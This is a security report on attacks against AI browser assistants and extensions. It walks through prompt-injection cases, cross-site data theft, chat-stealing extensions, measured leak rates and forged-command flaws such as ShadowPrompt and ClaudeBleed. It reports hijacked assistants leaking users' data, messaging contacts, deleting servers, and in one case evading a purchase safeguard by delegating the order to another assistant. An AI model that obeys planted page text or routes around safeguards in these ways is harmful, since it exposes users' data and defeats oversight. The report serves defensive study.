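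The extension needed permission to read and change the sites the user visits, and permission to store data. Many popular extensions request both, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers*. A website can draw a fake sidebar without any permission, but only on its own pages. An extension can draw one on other sites, such as a bank's site or a news site.

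SquareX showed that an attacker can build such a sidebar, but it reports no trial with users to measure how many people it would deceive. It asserts, plausibly, that users will probably trust the copy because it looks and works like the original. Kaspersky described the attack as only theoretical at the time. SquareX, like most firms that publish such findings, also has a commercial interest in extensions being seen as dangerous.

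Barriers around the real assistant do little against this attack. OpenAI had announced that the agent in Atlas could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. SecurityWeek points out that these limits have little effect if the user follows the fake sidebar's instructions, since the user can do all of those things. The user can no longer be sure that the assistant wrote what the sidebar displays, even though the real assistant's output remains secret and unaltered. SquareX reported its findings to OpenAI and Perplexity.

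### Extensions that read and change chats

On a chat app's own website, the conversation is in the page's DOM, so any extension with access to the site can read it. What the page's own scripts can read does not matter much, because the page is not hostile.

OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two browser extensions that copied users' conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek and sent them to the attackers' server every 30 minutes, along with the addresses of all open tabs. One had over 600,000 users and the other over 300,000. Both imitated a legitimate product from AITOPIA and provided a working AI sidebar. The larger one carried Google's "Featured" badge, which indicates that an extension follows recommended practices.

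The attackers needed permission to read the content of all websites. A sidebar that promises to help on any page has a believable reason to request such a broad permission. The extensions also asked users to let them collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data" and began copying when users clicked yes. OX Security reported the extensions to Google on 29 December 2025, and both were still available the next day. They are no longer in the Chrome Web Store, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats*.

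Microsoft investigated the same extensions and in March 2026 reported activity in more than 20,000 organisations that use its security software. It found that later updates turned data collection back on for users who had refused consent. In some cases an agentic browser had installed the extensions without the user's explicit approval, which Microsoft took as a sign that their names and descriptions were convincing. The figure of 900,000 is the number of installations. Nobody has published how many people's chats the attackers obtained, and some people who installed the extensions may never have used ChatGPT or DeepSeek in that browser.

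Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 18 high-risk browser extensions that posed as AI tools. One, an email assistant called Supersonic AI, read messages displayed in Gmail and sent their full text to an outside server. In a test, Unit 42 saw it send data that included a login code. Such an extension needs only a content script on the mail site. Encryption between the browser and Gmail doesn't help, because the extension reads the text after the browser has decrypted it. Google removed the 18 extensions or warned their owners. In July 2026, an extension that promised to improve users' prompts turned out to be taking chats from nine AI services, affecting about 100,000 people, according to *Шпион в браузере*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал.

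The access that lets an extension copy an answer also lets it rewrite the answer on the screen, though OX Security and Microsoft do not report that the two large extensions did so. The browser security firm LayerX focused on changes to prompts. It pointed out that the prompt box is normally part of the DOM too. An extension can therefore change a question before the user sends it, or enter questions of its own.

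One of LayerX's two demonstrations concerned Gemini in Google Workspace, which appears as a side panel in Gmail, Docs and other apps. LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* found that Google writes this panel into the app's own DOM, although it looks like a browser side panel. It therefore belongs in the first row of the table. LayerX's extension could type into the panel and read the replies, even after the user had closed it. Gemini can search all the mail and files that the user can open, including files shared by others, so an extension that reaches the panel can obtain text that was never on the screen.

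An extension may not need to request any of Chrome's named permissions to do this, but its developer must still list the sites on which its content scripts run or request access to those sites. LayerX's claim that any extension can do this "without any special permissions" is therefore true only in a narrow sense, and LayerX itself says elsewhere that the extension needs scripting access to the DOM. Users often grant this kind of access. By LayerX's count, 99% of enterprise users have at least one extension installed and 53% have more than ten. Some legitimate extensions are built to store prompts and insert them into chat apps, so a store reviewer can't treat this behaviour as proof of malice.

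SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data* reports that Google did not consider LayerX's finding a software vulnerability. LayerX agreed that the finding did not need an entry in the public register of flaws, and called it a weakness instead. Google's position is consistent with how browsers work, because an extension with access to a site is supposed to be able to read and change that site, including any chat there.

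Google reacted very differently to a similar problem in Chrome's own Gemini panel. The panel is outside the web page, but Chrome filled it by loading the Gemini website. In October 2025 Unit 42 reported to Google that an extension could alter that website inside the panel and run its own code there. The extension needed the declarativeNetRequest permission, which allows blocking or changing web traffic and is commonly used by ad blockers. Unit 42 notes that altering the Gemini site in an ordinary tab is allowed by design and gives the attacker no special powers. In the panel, however, Chrome had given the site access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone, so the injected code had that access too. The code could also display a phishing page in the panel, which users have good reason to trust.

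Google classed this as a high-severity vulnerability, CVE-2026-0628, and fixed it in early January 2026. Where an assistant runs therefore affects both what an attacker can do and whether the vendor considers it a vulnerability. The browser maker will fix flaws that let attackers into the browser's own panel, but people who use an assistant in a tab or in a page's DOM have to protect themselves by choosing extensions carefully.

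Other assistants have had flaws similar to the Gemini one. In September 2026 the researcher Gal Weizman disclosed a way for one extension to take over the AI assistants in five Chromium-based products (Trent, 2026, *Security Check-in Quick Hits*). The extension needed only the permissions that people usually give an ad blocker (Loupia, 2026, *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données*). The method mainly issues commands to the assistant, which is a separate problem from changing what it displays. But it confirms that placing the panel outside the page, which protects it from the page, does not automatically protect it from other extensions.

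### Text placed in a form or a shared document

Users often want the assistant's output in the page itself. For example, the assistant drafts a complaint in its side panel, and the user clicks "Insert" to move it into a form on a shop's website. The draft then has only the protection described in the first row of the table, however safe the panel was.

A web page's scripts can read text as soon as it appears in a form field, although many people assume that the site receives it only when they press "Send". If the assistant includes a private detail by mistake and the user deletes it before sending, the site may already have a copy. 1Password similarly says of passwords that whoever controls a malicious page can take whatever the user fills in. The attacker needs no permission because the user or the assistant has entered the text into the page.

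In a shared document, the page itself may be trustworthy, and the risk comes from the other people who can open it. The same-origin policy does not distinguish between them because they all load the document from the same address. Only the document service controls who can see the text, and it applies the same permissions to an inserted summary as to the rest of the document.

Once a summary is in a shared document, everyone with access to the document can read it, including people the owner adds later and, if link sharing is on, anyone who obtains the link. Anyone with editing rights can change it. Deleting the summary may not withdraw it, because many services keep earlier versions that collaborators can open.

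An assistant's answer does not keep the permissions of the material it draws on. Suppose an assistant in an office suite answers a question about next year's budget using a salary file that only the user and two managers may open. If the user inserts the answer into the team's planning document, the whole team can read the salary figures, even though they still cannot open the file. No attack has occurred, and the browser and the document service have both enforced their rules correctly.

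Inserting the assistant's summary into a document also hides the fact that the assistant wrote it. A document's history normally credits a change to the account that made it, so colleagues see the summary as the user's own words. If a hostile comment caused the model to write something false, that statement now appears under the user's name. A colleague's assistant that later reads the document will encounter it as an ordinary sentence from a known co-worker.

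The user's last chance to stop any of this is before the text enters the page, while the draft is still in a panel the page cannot access. An agent that writes into pages without being asked removes that chance.

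## Does the same-origin policy still hold when an assistant carries text between sites?

The same-origin policy still holds for scripts, but it doesn't cover an assistant that reads text on one site and types it into another.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to check a delivery on a shop's website, where the order page shows a home address. The user then opens a forum and asks the assistant to reply to a post. The text of the order page is still in the assistant's interaction history. If the reply mentions the address, the forum's owner and everyone who reads the thread can see it.

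Wang and colleagues explain that the browser's check takes place when a script tries to read data. The browser labels the forum's scripts with the forum's origin and the order data with the shop's origin. If a forum script tries to read the order data, the browser compares the two labels and refuses. When the assistant carries the address, no forum script tries to read anything, so nothing triggers the comparison. The browser lets the assistant read the shop's page and type in the forum because the user can do both. A check when the assistant types the reply could not identify the address as the shop's data, because the model composed the reply from its whole history and no label shows which phrase came from the shop.

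An attacker who wanted the address used to need a flaw in the shop's website, such as cross-site scripting. Now the attacker only has to place text on a page that the assistant visits later, and the shop's developers have no flaw to fix.

### Trust zones and the flows between them

Trail of Bits attacked several agentic browsers and sorted the ways in which data can go astray. It distinguishes four trust zones, between which data should not move freely:

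- The chat context holds the conversation and the assistant's working state.
- Third-party servers run the language model, so whatever the assistant reads usually ends up there too.
- Browsing origins are the websites the user visits. Each is a zone of its own.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' sites and documents.

Four kinds of violation are possible, each of which is a flow across one of these borders.

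| Violation | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Untrusted content enters the chat context | A PDF leads the assistant to state a false fact |
| Context in | Private data from a website enters the chat context | The assistant reads the user's mail |
| Reverse context in | The chat context changes something in the user's websites or browser | The assistant logs the user in to a site |
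| Context out | Data from the chat context leaves in a request to the outside | The assistant opens a web address that contains the user's name |

"Violation" is a strong word for some of these flows, since a user who asks for a summary of the morning's mail wants private data in the chat. The damage comes mostly from combining flows. Injection alone can plant a falsehood, but combined with context out, it can leak whatever is already in the chat. If the assistant can also fetch private data from sites where the user is logged in, an attacker can reach data far beyond the current conversation. Trail of Bits also combined injection with reverse context in, so that a request to summarise a page silently logged the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then enter private information there, thinking the account is their own.

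Trail of Bits does not name the products because their makers declined coordinated disclosure. It calls leaking chat content highly effective but gives no success rates, so its findings show what is possible but not how often it happens. It also notes that many agentic browsers run Chromium versions that are weeks or months behind on security fixes, which lets an attacker combine an injection with an ordinary browser bug.

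One of its cases involves no second website at first. The researchers sent an Instagram user a direct message containing instructions for the assistant. When the user asked the assistant to summarise the page or the latest message, it followed those instructions and collected the names of contacts or pieces of other conversations. The attacker's message and the victim's contacts both come from Instagram's origin, so comparing origins would not reveal the attack. The assistant could also send the data out through Instagram's chat, so that the data never leaves the site. Extending the same-origin policy to assistants, as Trail of Bits proposes, would therefore not stop every leak on sites that display other people's posts.

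### What seven products could read and do

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. They built small websites on two domains and wrote on each page that a person called Alice liked certain animals, so they could tell which pages an assistant had read by the animals it named. Other pages had boxes for ordinary text and for passwords.

The researchers recorded a "yes" if an assistant complied once. If it did not comply, they tried at least three more times in fresh chats. A "no" in the table therefore means that the product did not comply in those attempts. It may lack the ability, or its model may have declined.

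| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads masked passwords | Types into a page when the user asks | Uses past chats across tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | No | After permission to switch to Agent Mode | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, in its logged-in setting | Yes | Yes |
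| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes |

The seven products followed no common rule. Edge ignored all frames, even those from the same site, but read other sites' open tabs without asking. Comet read frames from other sites but did not read those sites' open tabs without asking. Firefox was the most cautious. It sent the model only the text of the outer page, after the user clicked a button, and showed the user the prompt it had sent. It also had the most limited capabilities of the seven, according to the University of Washington.

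The assistants that read frames did so in different ways. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude missed text in another site's frame if the user would have had to scroll to see it. The researchers infer that both saw the frame only as an image, for instance in a screenshot, which shows every site on the screen without recording which origin each part came from. But both products could also read a password that the screen showed as dots. An image would not reveal the password, so they must have used the DOM or something like it, and Claude said so when the researchers asked. A browser maker that wants to keep sites apart therefore has to control both ways of reading a page.

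Unlike the others, Claude for Chrome is an extension with permission to access every site. It was the only product that ran its own JavaScript in web pages, including inside frames from other sites. Anyone who steered it could act with the authority of whatever page it was working on. The researchers had turned on a setting that lets Claude carry out its plans without asking each time.

### The theft in Atlas and the preconditions elsewhere

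An attacker can steal text from another site this way only if the assistant reads that site, can write or send what it has read, and follows instructions on the attacker's page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas's Agent Mode met all three conditions. Their test page got Atlas to summarise a frame from another site and enter the summary in a form, which was automatically submitted to their server. They also made the reverse attack work, in which the framed page takes text from the page around it, and they find this more worrying.

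Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could read the other site and write to the page, but their models refused to follow the page's instructions. The researchers demonstrated theft on one other product. On these three, they found the preconditions for it, and in the tests only the models' refusals kept the page from taking the other site's data.

A related attack makes the assistant act on another site, for example by submitting a form, instead of reading from it. In one test, Claude changed the text of an outer page on instructions from a frame from a different site. Claude asked the user first and the user agreed, so the test showed that Claude could act across sites but was not a complete attack.

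All the vendors had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. (Microsoft also supported the research with gifts.) OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full prompt injection attack. Perplexity also declined it, according to the University of Washington, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond.

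The researchers wanted to know what happens after an injection succeeds, and they found that on Atlas a page could then obtain another site's text. OpenAI was right that the injection used on Atlas was simplified, but the researchers were not trying to find a clever one. New injections appear regularly for all these products, so a vendor that waits for a complete attack before examining its architecture will probably face one. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that users avoid agentic browsers for now.

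### Memory that mixes websites

Near the end of the tests, the researchers asked Comet which animals Alice liked. It correctly listed seven, citing past conversations and pages the user had visited. Users would want this from a good memory, but it also shows that Comet had gathered information from separate pages in one place.

Atlas and Gemini drew on past chats in the same way, though not always accurately. Atlas suggested that users compare two tabs by naming each one in the chat and then asking about both. When the researchers tried this, some answers included information from pages they had visited earlier, because Atlas had kept the text but no longer linked it to the right page.

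Roesner suspects that assistants mix content from different origins when they revise and compress their memories. In an example from the University of Washington, a Reddit page tells an assistant to post the user's bank number the next time it visits Reddit. The assistant might recognise the trick at first but fall for it once the instruction is in its memory. The researchers did not demonstrate this attack, but the confusion they saw in Atlas makes it plausible.

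A page can contaminate an assistant's memory without an injection, as the false bank telephone number from the same study illustrates. Closing a hostile tab stops its scripts but does not erase what the assistant has stored from the page, and the user may have no easy way to find out which later answers it has influenced. Brave, Edge and Firefox also saved their chats but did not draw on them across tabs in the tests. Claude for Chrome did not appear to save its conversations to the user's account.

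### How often assistants leak

Roesner and Kohlbrenner established which leaks were possible. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure how often they happen.

In each run, the user first asks the assistant to do an ordinary task on a source page that contains private information. The user then gives it another ordinary task, such as replying to a comment, on a receiving page where the researchers have planted a request for the private information. The source pages fall into ten categories: e-commerce, banking, airlines, email, calendars, messages, HR portals, documents, insurance and pharmacies. The receiving pages imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, which gives 50 pairs. GPT-5.4 generated most of the pages, so the tests exposed no real person's data and posted nothing to real services.

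The researchers tested three open-source products (VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS) and two closed ones (Comet and Atlas). They ran each pair 100 times on the open-source products but only three times on the closed ones, which they had to operate by hand. A run counted as a violation only if the assistant wrote exactly the data requested in the planted text. A run in which the assistant gave away half an address did not count, so the violation rates may be too low.

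BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked in 81% to 100% of runs when the receiving page was a Google Form, depending on the source category. On Reddit it leaked in 3% to 42%. The attacker's position probably explains much of the difference. On Google Forms the attacker controls the whole page, and a form is a natural place to ask for personal details, whereas on Reddit the attacker is only a user posting a comment.

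Those figures are for text the researchers wrote by hand. They also used a program in which one model repeatedly rewrites the planted text and another scores how well each version works. This raised the average rate on Reddit from 20% to 54%. A low rate against a fixed set of injections is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

The closed products did not do much better. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked in 99 of its 150 runs, including 29 of the 30 on Google Forms. Comet leaked in 92 of 150 when it ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. These totals are more informative than the results for single pairs, because an assistant that leaks half the time will, by chance, leak in all three runs of a set about one time in eight.

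BrowserOS already includes a warning about prompt injection in its standing instructions to the model, and it leaked less than SeeAct, an older tool. With GPT-5.4-mini, SeeAct's leak rate exceeded 80% on 32 of the 50 pairs, while BrowserOS's did so on 21. The warning may have helped, but the tools differ in other ways too.

Made-up pages could be easier to attack than real ones, so the researchers repeated a small part of the test on saved copies of real pages. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked in 40% to 98% of those runs, which suggests the made-up pages did not cause the leaks.

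### Leaks without an attacker

SOPBench also produced a leak rate of 1.00 with no attacker present, meaning that every run leaked. The test was too narrow to show that agentic browsers constantly leak private data by accident.

The test covered only BrowserOS, with three categories of source page and three of receiving page. In every run, the receiving page embedded the source page in a frame, and the user's request, such as writing a summary of the whole page in a text box, naturally covered both. The result shows that BrowserOS does not check origins when carrying out such a request. It is little evidence of how often users meet this situation, which is rare for sensitive pages.

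The researchers also ran the main test without the planted text. They observed no leaks when the assistants visited the source page and then a separate receiving page, with the private information still in their history. Having another site's text in memory was not enough to make the assistants write it in the wrong place, because the receiving page also had to contain something requesting it.

### Did the user authorise the transfer?

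People often copy text between websites, and the same-origin policy has never prevented it. Wang and colleagues do not count manual copying and pasting as a violation, and a clear instruction to an assistant seems no different. A user who asks for an email summarising a news article has authorised that transfer, and an assistant that refused would be of little use.

This objection has some force against the framed-page test, because the frame was part of the page the user asked the assistant to summarize. Wang and colleagues still count the result as a violation because the user never explicitly asked to move data between sites. Tests by Roesner and Kohlbrenner further support that judgment. Gemini and Comet read text in other sites' frames even when it was scrolled out of view, and users can hardly have agreed to let an assistant copy text they could not see.

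The objection does not hold for the attacks. The user asked for a reply to a comment, and the assistant posted details from a pharmacy account, which nobody had authorised. To tell authorised transfers from unauthorised ones, software would need to record where each piece of text came from, as Wang and colleagues' prototype, SOPGuard, does.

Whether an assistant refuses a planted instruction may depend heavily on how the attacker words it. A vendor could cite Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, in which Gemini, Claude and Comet all declined to follow a page's instructions even though the user had told them to do what the page said. But the researchers had openly labelled those instructions as being for an AI agent. SOPBench's planted text looked like a normal part of each page, and Comet often followed it. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this is not a controlled comparison.

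Some products also ask the user to confirm risky actions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner doubt that this provides much protection. Earlier research on security warnings found that people don't reliably notice or heed them, and that frequent requests for permission make people less careful.

### Zenity's demonstrations on five products

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the company Zenity presented attacks on Claude in Chrome (the extension that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested as Claude for Chrome), Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Edge with Copilot. Zenity calls the attacks "zero-click" because the victim never has to click on anything malicious. The assistant comes across the hostile content while doing an ordinary task the victim gave it.

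The attack on Claude began with an email and a request to summarise the inbox. Claude sent out the contents of the user's Gmail and shared their entire Google Drive with the attacker, who also gained control of their Slack, X and Claude accounts, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. The Gmail leak resembles the Instagram case, because the hostile email and the rest of the mail share an origin. The attack then spread to sites with other origins because Claude could use every account the user was logged in to. It worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting.

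SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that a comment under a post on X was enough to hijack Atlas. While carrying out a harmless request about the post, Atlas went to WhatsApp, read the contact list and sent phishing messages to everyone on it. In a second demonstration, it filled an Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's safeguards prevented Atlas from clicking the final purchase button, so it asked Amazon's own shopping assistant to place the order. The safeguards did not restrict what Atlas could ask another assistant to do.

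The remaining demonstrations mostly concern boundaries other than the same-origin policy. A calendar invitation led Comet to read files on the user's computer and hand over the contents of an unlocked 1Password vault. Zenity (2026) first disclosed this problem in March. Gemini and Edge reached programs on the user's machine that websites should not be able to control. Gemini deleted servers in a cloud account, and Edge corrupted a database. These cases show how much damage a hijacked assistant can do, but they are weaker evidence about the same-origin policy than the attacks on Claude and Atlas.

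Zenity also found that an attacker can plant false entries in the browsing history, which the assistant later treats as facts about the user. Notebookcheck reports that the entries stay until the user deletes them. The assistant gets the false information from the browser's records and may never have read the attacker's page.

Zenity's demonstration shows that an attack can succeed, but not how often it does. The company sells protection for AI agents and announced a $125 million funding round in the same week, so it had a strong incentive to choose striking examples. Its results still weaken the argument that models will refuse injected instructions, because Gemini, Claude and Comet all followed the instructions Zenity injected, after refusing a simple injection a few months earlier.

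Some vendors issued patches and others said the products were working as intended, according to Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. Anthropic classed the Claude reports, which it received in December 2025 and January 2026, as "informative". OpenAI acknowledged its report in January. SecurityWeek described both sets of findings as still unpatched in August.

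In *PleaseFix*, Zenity's co-founder Bargury (2026) partly agrees with the vendors who see no bug. Bargury calls the weaknesses "design choices, not vulnerabilities" and says the products rely mainly on safety training to contain them. If so, a vendor can block a particular attack without removing the access that made it possible. For example, Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files, and Zenity got around the block twice.

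### Which products have changed since

The products in these studies have changed quickly, and some of the results are already out of date. Chrome with Gemini could not type into pages when Roesner and Kohlbrenner began their tests. Google released Auto Browse before they finished, which put Gemini among the products that met the preconditions for theft. Google also describes "origin sets", which limit the sites the assistant can reach during a task.

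Claude in Chrome left beta in August 2026 and is available on all of Anthropic's paid plans, with built-in defences against prompt injection, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). Better defences should reduce the number of successful attacks, but if the extension can still read one site and write to another, an injection that gets past the defences can carry data between the two.

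OpenAI released Atlas, the only product on which Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed a theft, in October 2025 and scheduled it to stop working on 9 August 2026. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to the ChatGPT desktop app, which can work with multiple tabs and logged-in accounts, and to a Chrome extension. Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026) reports that by October the extension could fill in forms and send messages in the user's own tabs. The leak rates measured for Atlas may not apply to these successors, which have different designs and newer models. Researchers would have to repeat the tests to find out whether the successors keep sites apart any better.

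## How can an assistant tell its user's commands from messages sent by pages and other extensions?

To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker has to get the model to follow instructions in a page. An attacker who can pass off a message as the user's request does not have to trick the model, because the model is designed to carry out the user's requests. The defence against forged requests is ordinary software in the part of the assistant that receives messages and separates the user's commands from everything else.

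### The parts of an AI extension

Lee and colleagues examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions, and found much the same arrangement of content script, background script and task panel in all nine. The content script runs in the web page's process, which an attacker might take over, so the browser lets it do little more than send messages and use the extension's storage. The background script has the extension's full permissions and shares a trusted process with the panel. BrowserOS, one of the two browsers, includes its agent as a built-in extension of this kind. Vibe, the other, runs the panel in its own process and the agent in more privileged parts of the browser, but it also keeps the agent's work separate from web pages.

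The assistant's parts exchange messages through the browser's main process. The background script receives the user's commands from the panel and page text from the content script. If that script accepts a command that came from a page, the model receives an attacker's words as the user's request.

The browser labels each message with its sender's origin, which an assistant can use to help tell its user's commands from other messages. Messages from the assistant's panel carry the extension's own origin, and messages from a content script carry the origin of the page the script is working on. A page cannot fake the label because it comes from the browser's own records. Developers can also allow certain websites or other extensions to send messages to their extension. They still have to check the labels, though, and a label shows only the origin, not whose code sent the message.

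### Too many trusted addresses

Claude's Chrome extension accepted requests from Anthropic's website as well as from its own panel. Anthropic had built this feature to give new users a demonstration, according to the security firm Koi. But the extension accepted requests from every host under claude.ai, not only the main site.

One of those hosts served a CAPTCHA, a test that tells people from bots, written by another company, Arkose Labs. An old version still on the server had a cross-site scripting flaw because it displayed text from messages without sanitizing it and did not check which page had sent them. A hostile website could use the flaw to run its own script on the trusted host, and Claude's extension would treat that script's requests as the user's.

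Koi called the attack ShadowPrompt. The user only had to visit the hostile site and would see nothing unusual. In Koi's demonstration, the site gained lasting access to the user's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. An attacker could also have read the user's chats with the model or sent email in the user's name. The extension had more than three million users.

Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic released a version that accepts requests only from the exact origin of claude.ai. People with older versions remained at risk while the faulty CAPTCHA was online, so Anthropic reopened the report two weeks later. Arkose Labs fixed the CAPTCHA on 19 February.

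Either fix stops this attack, but the exact-origin check is more durable because it does not depend on every host under the domain being secure. With its broad list, the extension treated all those hosts as one party, although one of them was running another company's code.

### Other people's code on a trusted site

After the fix, Claude's extension still accepted requests from claude.ai itself. In April 2026 LayerX reported that another extension could send requests from that site. When an extension runs a script in a website's main world, the browser labels the script's messages with the site's origin, so Claude's extension could not distinguish such a script from Anthropic's. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* describes the mistake as trusting a command's origin instead of its execution context, meaning the code that sent it.

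The flaw became known as ClaudeBleed. The hostile extension only had to list claude.ai as a site where it runs, and Claude then gave it access to other sites. LayerX used the flaw to share a Google Drive file with an outsider and to take source code from a private GitHub repository. LayerX also had Claude email a summary of the user's last five messages to an outside address and then delete the sent email.

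The error was in Claude's extension, which took commands from a website that other extensions could change. LayerX says the flaw breaks Chrome's security model for extensions, but that seems too broad, because Chrome deliberately lets extensions change websites.

Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but LayerX found that approvals were not tied to particular actions and that software could give them in the user's place. A hostile extension could also change what Claude saw on a page so that a risky action looked harmless. In CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*, Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security considers this the most sophisticated part of the attack. He concludes that monitoring an agent's prompts is not enough, because the agent's actions can look legitimate from the inside.

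Anthropic told LayerX on 28 April that it already knew of the problem and that an upcoming release would remove the feature that accepted these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept the feature but required the user's approval for actions such as opening a page or summarising it. The request appears in Claude's side panel, where another extension cannot click on it.

The new approval step made the attack harder under the default setting, "Ask before acting", but it has no effect under "Act without asking". LayerX also found that a hostile extension could start a session that behaved as if the user had chosen "Act without asking", even when the user had chosen "Ask before acting". Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

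The patch limited what a command could do but did not verify who had sent it. LayerX recommends that the extension require signed requests, trust specific extensions instead of origins, and tie each approval to one action. Signed requests may not help much, because scripts in a page's main world share its data. If Anthropic's page can sign a request, an intruding script may be able to as well. Anthropic first said it would remove the feature, which would be simpler and more reliable, but the website could no longer start browser tasks for the user.

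Later reports, including *Claude's AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026), describe further ways to bypass Claude's safeguards. A confirmation step is therefore good evidence that the user consented only if no other software can complete it.

### Browser panels that load a website

The flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel, CVE-2026-0628, had a related cause. Unit 42 describes a hierarchy of privileges in which extensions rank above websites but below the browser, so they may change websites but must not control the browser. The Gemini panel broke this hierarchy because it combined the browser's powers with a website's content.

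Unit 42's test extension only required the user to open Gemini, and it could then use the camera and microphone without consent. Google fixed the flaw in Chrome 143, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated its severity at 8.8 out of 10.

Gal Weizman's September 2026 attack, which Weizman's company Forever Security calls BragJack, exploits the same kind of weakness in five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes each assistant as having a "brain" on the company's servers and a "body" in the browser, which can see the screen and take actions. The body accepts commands from one trusted web page, such as Perplexity's website for Comet. An extension that could insert code into that page could send the body commands as if it were the vendor.

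The extension could control the agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. It could not do so in Chrome itself, but there it had the access to files and devices that Unit 42 had reported. Comet was the worst case because the extension could also read any file on the computer, take screenshots and obtain the browsing history.

Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on 2 July, and its severity rating was only 4.2. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no entry in the public register of flaws and rest on Forever Security's own account. Forever Security says it received a bounty for each of the five products, from $600 for Claude to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet, which suggests the vendors took the reports seriously. All the attacks were demonstrations, and The Hacker News reports no real ones.

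A browser maker can prevent extensions from altering a page loaded in the browser's own panel. The developer of an add-on assistant has less control, because one extension cannot revoke another's permission to change a website. The developer can avoid the problem only by not taking commands from websites.

### When an attacker takes over the page's process

Lee and colleagues studied an attacker who has no extension but has used a browser bug to take over the process that displays a hostile page. This assumption is strong but plausible, since by the researchers' count a flaw that allowed such a takeover became public for Chrome about every two months on average from 2023 to 2025. Site isolation is meant to contain the takeover, so in an ordinary browser the attacker usually needs a second bug, which is much harder to find, to reach other sites. The researchers tested whether an assistant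 makes the second bug unnecessary.

The assistant's content script runs in a process the attacker controls, so the attacker can send messages in its place. In eight of the nine products, the background scripts did not check whether a command had come from the panel, and they passed the forged commands to the model. The attacker could also request data from the extension's storage, which content scripts can read by default.

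The table shows what the attacker could do with forged commands and which stored data they could read. The extension uses an API key to access a model service, so anyone who steals the key can use the service at the user's expense. Most "no" entries mean that the product lacks the function.

| Product | Read other sites | Open web addresses | Click and type | Stored data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
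| Nanobrowser | Yes | Yes | Yes | API key, chats |
| Sider | Yes | No | No | API key, chats, email address |
| Eko | Yes | Yes | Yes | API key, chats |
| Magical | Yes | Yes | No | Name, email address |
| WebPilot | No | No | No | API key, chats |
| HARPA AI | Yes | No | No | API key, chats |
| Bardeen | Yes | Yes | No | Name, email address |
| BrowserOS | Yes | Yes | Yes | API key |
| Vibe | Yes | No | No | API key |

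WebPilot was the only product that resisted forged commands. It summarises certain pages and cannot control websites, so a forged command could not make it do anything dangerous. However, these limits did not protect its stored data.

In one demonstration, the researchers used BrowserOS to obtain the abstract of a paper from a test copy of a conference submission site. In another, Nanobrowser's stored chats showed that the user was looking for job candidates, and the hijacked agent wrote a phishing email about recruitment and sent it from the user's Gmail account. Both takeovers worked, but on an older version of Chromium with known bugs. To attack an up-to-date browser, an attacker would need a bug that the browser's developers have not yet fixed.

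Forged commands also worked better than text planted in a page. In the same study, planted text could make BrowserOS and Nanobrowser open a web address but failed whenever the attack needed several actions in a row, while forged commands carried out long sequences. The limit on planted text is not general, since Zenity's later attacks on other products took several steps using planted content.

The researchers chose most of the extensions from the first 40 results of a store search for "AI agent" in October 2025. They studied open-source browsers because closed ones are much harder to analyse, so the results don't show whether Atlas or Comet has the same flaw. The study does cover some widely used products, including Sider, which had six million users.

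BrowserOS had fixed the reported problems by the time the paper appeared, while the other vendors had not yet responded. But BrowserOS also changed its design and now sends commands to a small server on the user's computer. Lee and colleagues found that a web page could send false commands to this server without exploiting a browser bug, so the new design is easier to attack than the old one unless the server checks who sent them.

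### Four guidelines

Lee and colleagues recommend that developers check where commands come from, restrict access to storage, expose as little information as possible to web page processes, and protect the user's request from text in pages.

The background script accepts a command only if the sender's origin exactly matches the extension's own and the sender's full address exactly matches that of the task panel. The check works even when an attacker controls a page's process, because the browser's main process supplies the origin and address. If Claude's extension had followed this rule strictly, it would have taken commands only from its own panel, and neither ShadowPrompt nor ClaudeBleed would have worked. The rule would not have protected the Gemini panel, where the attacker's code ran inside the trusted page.

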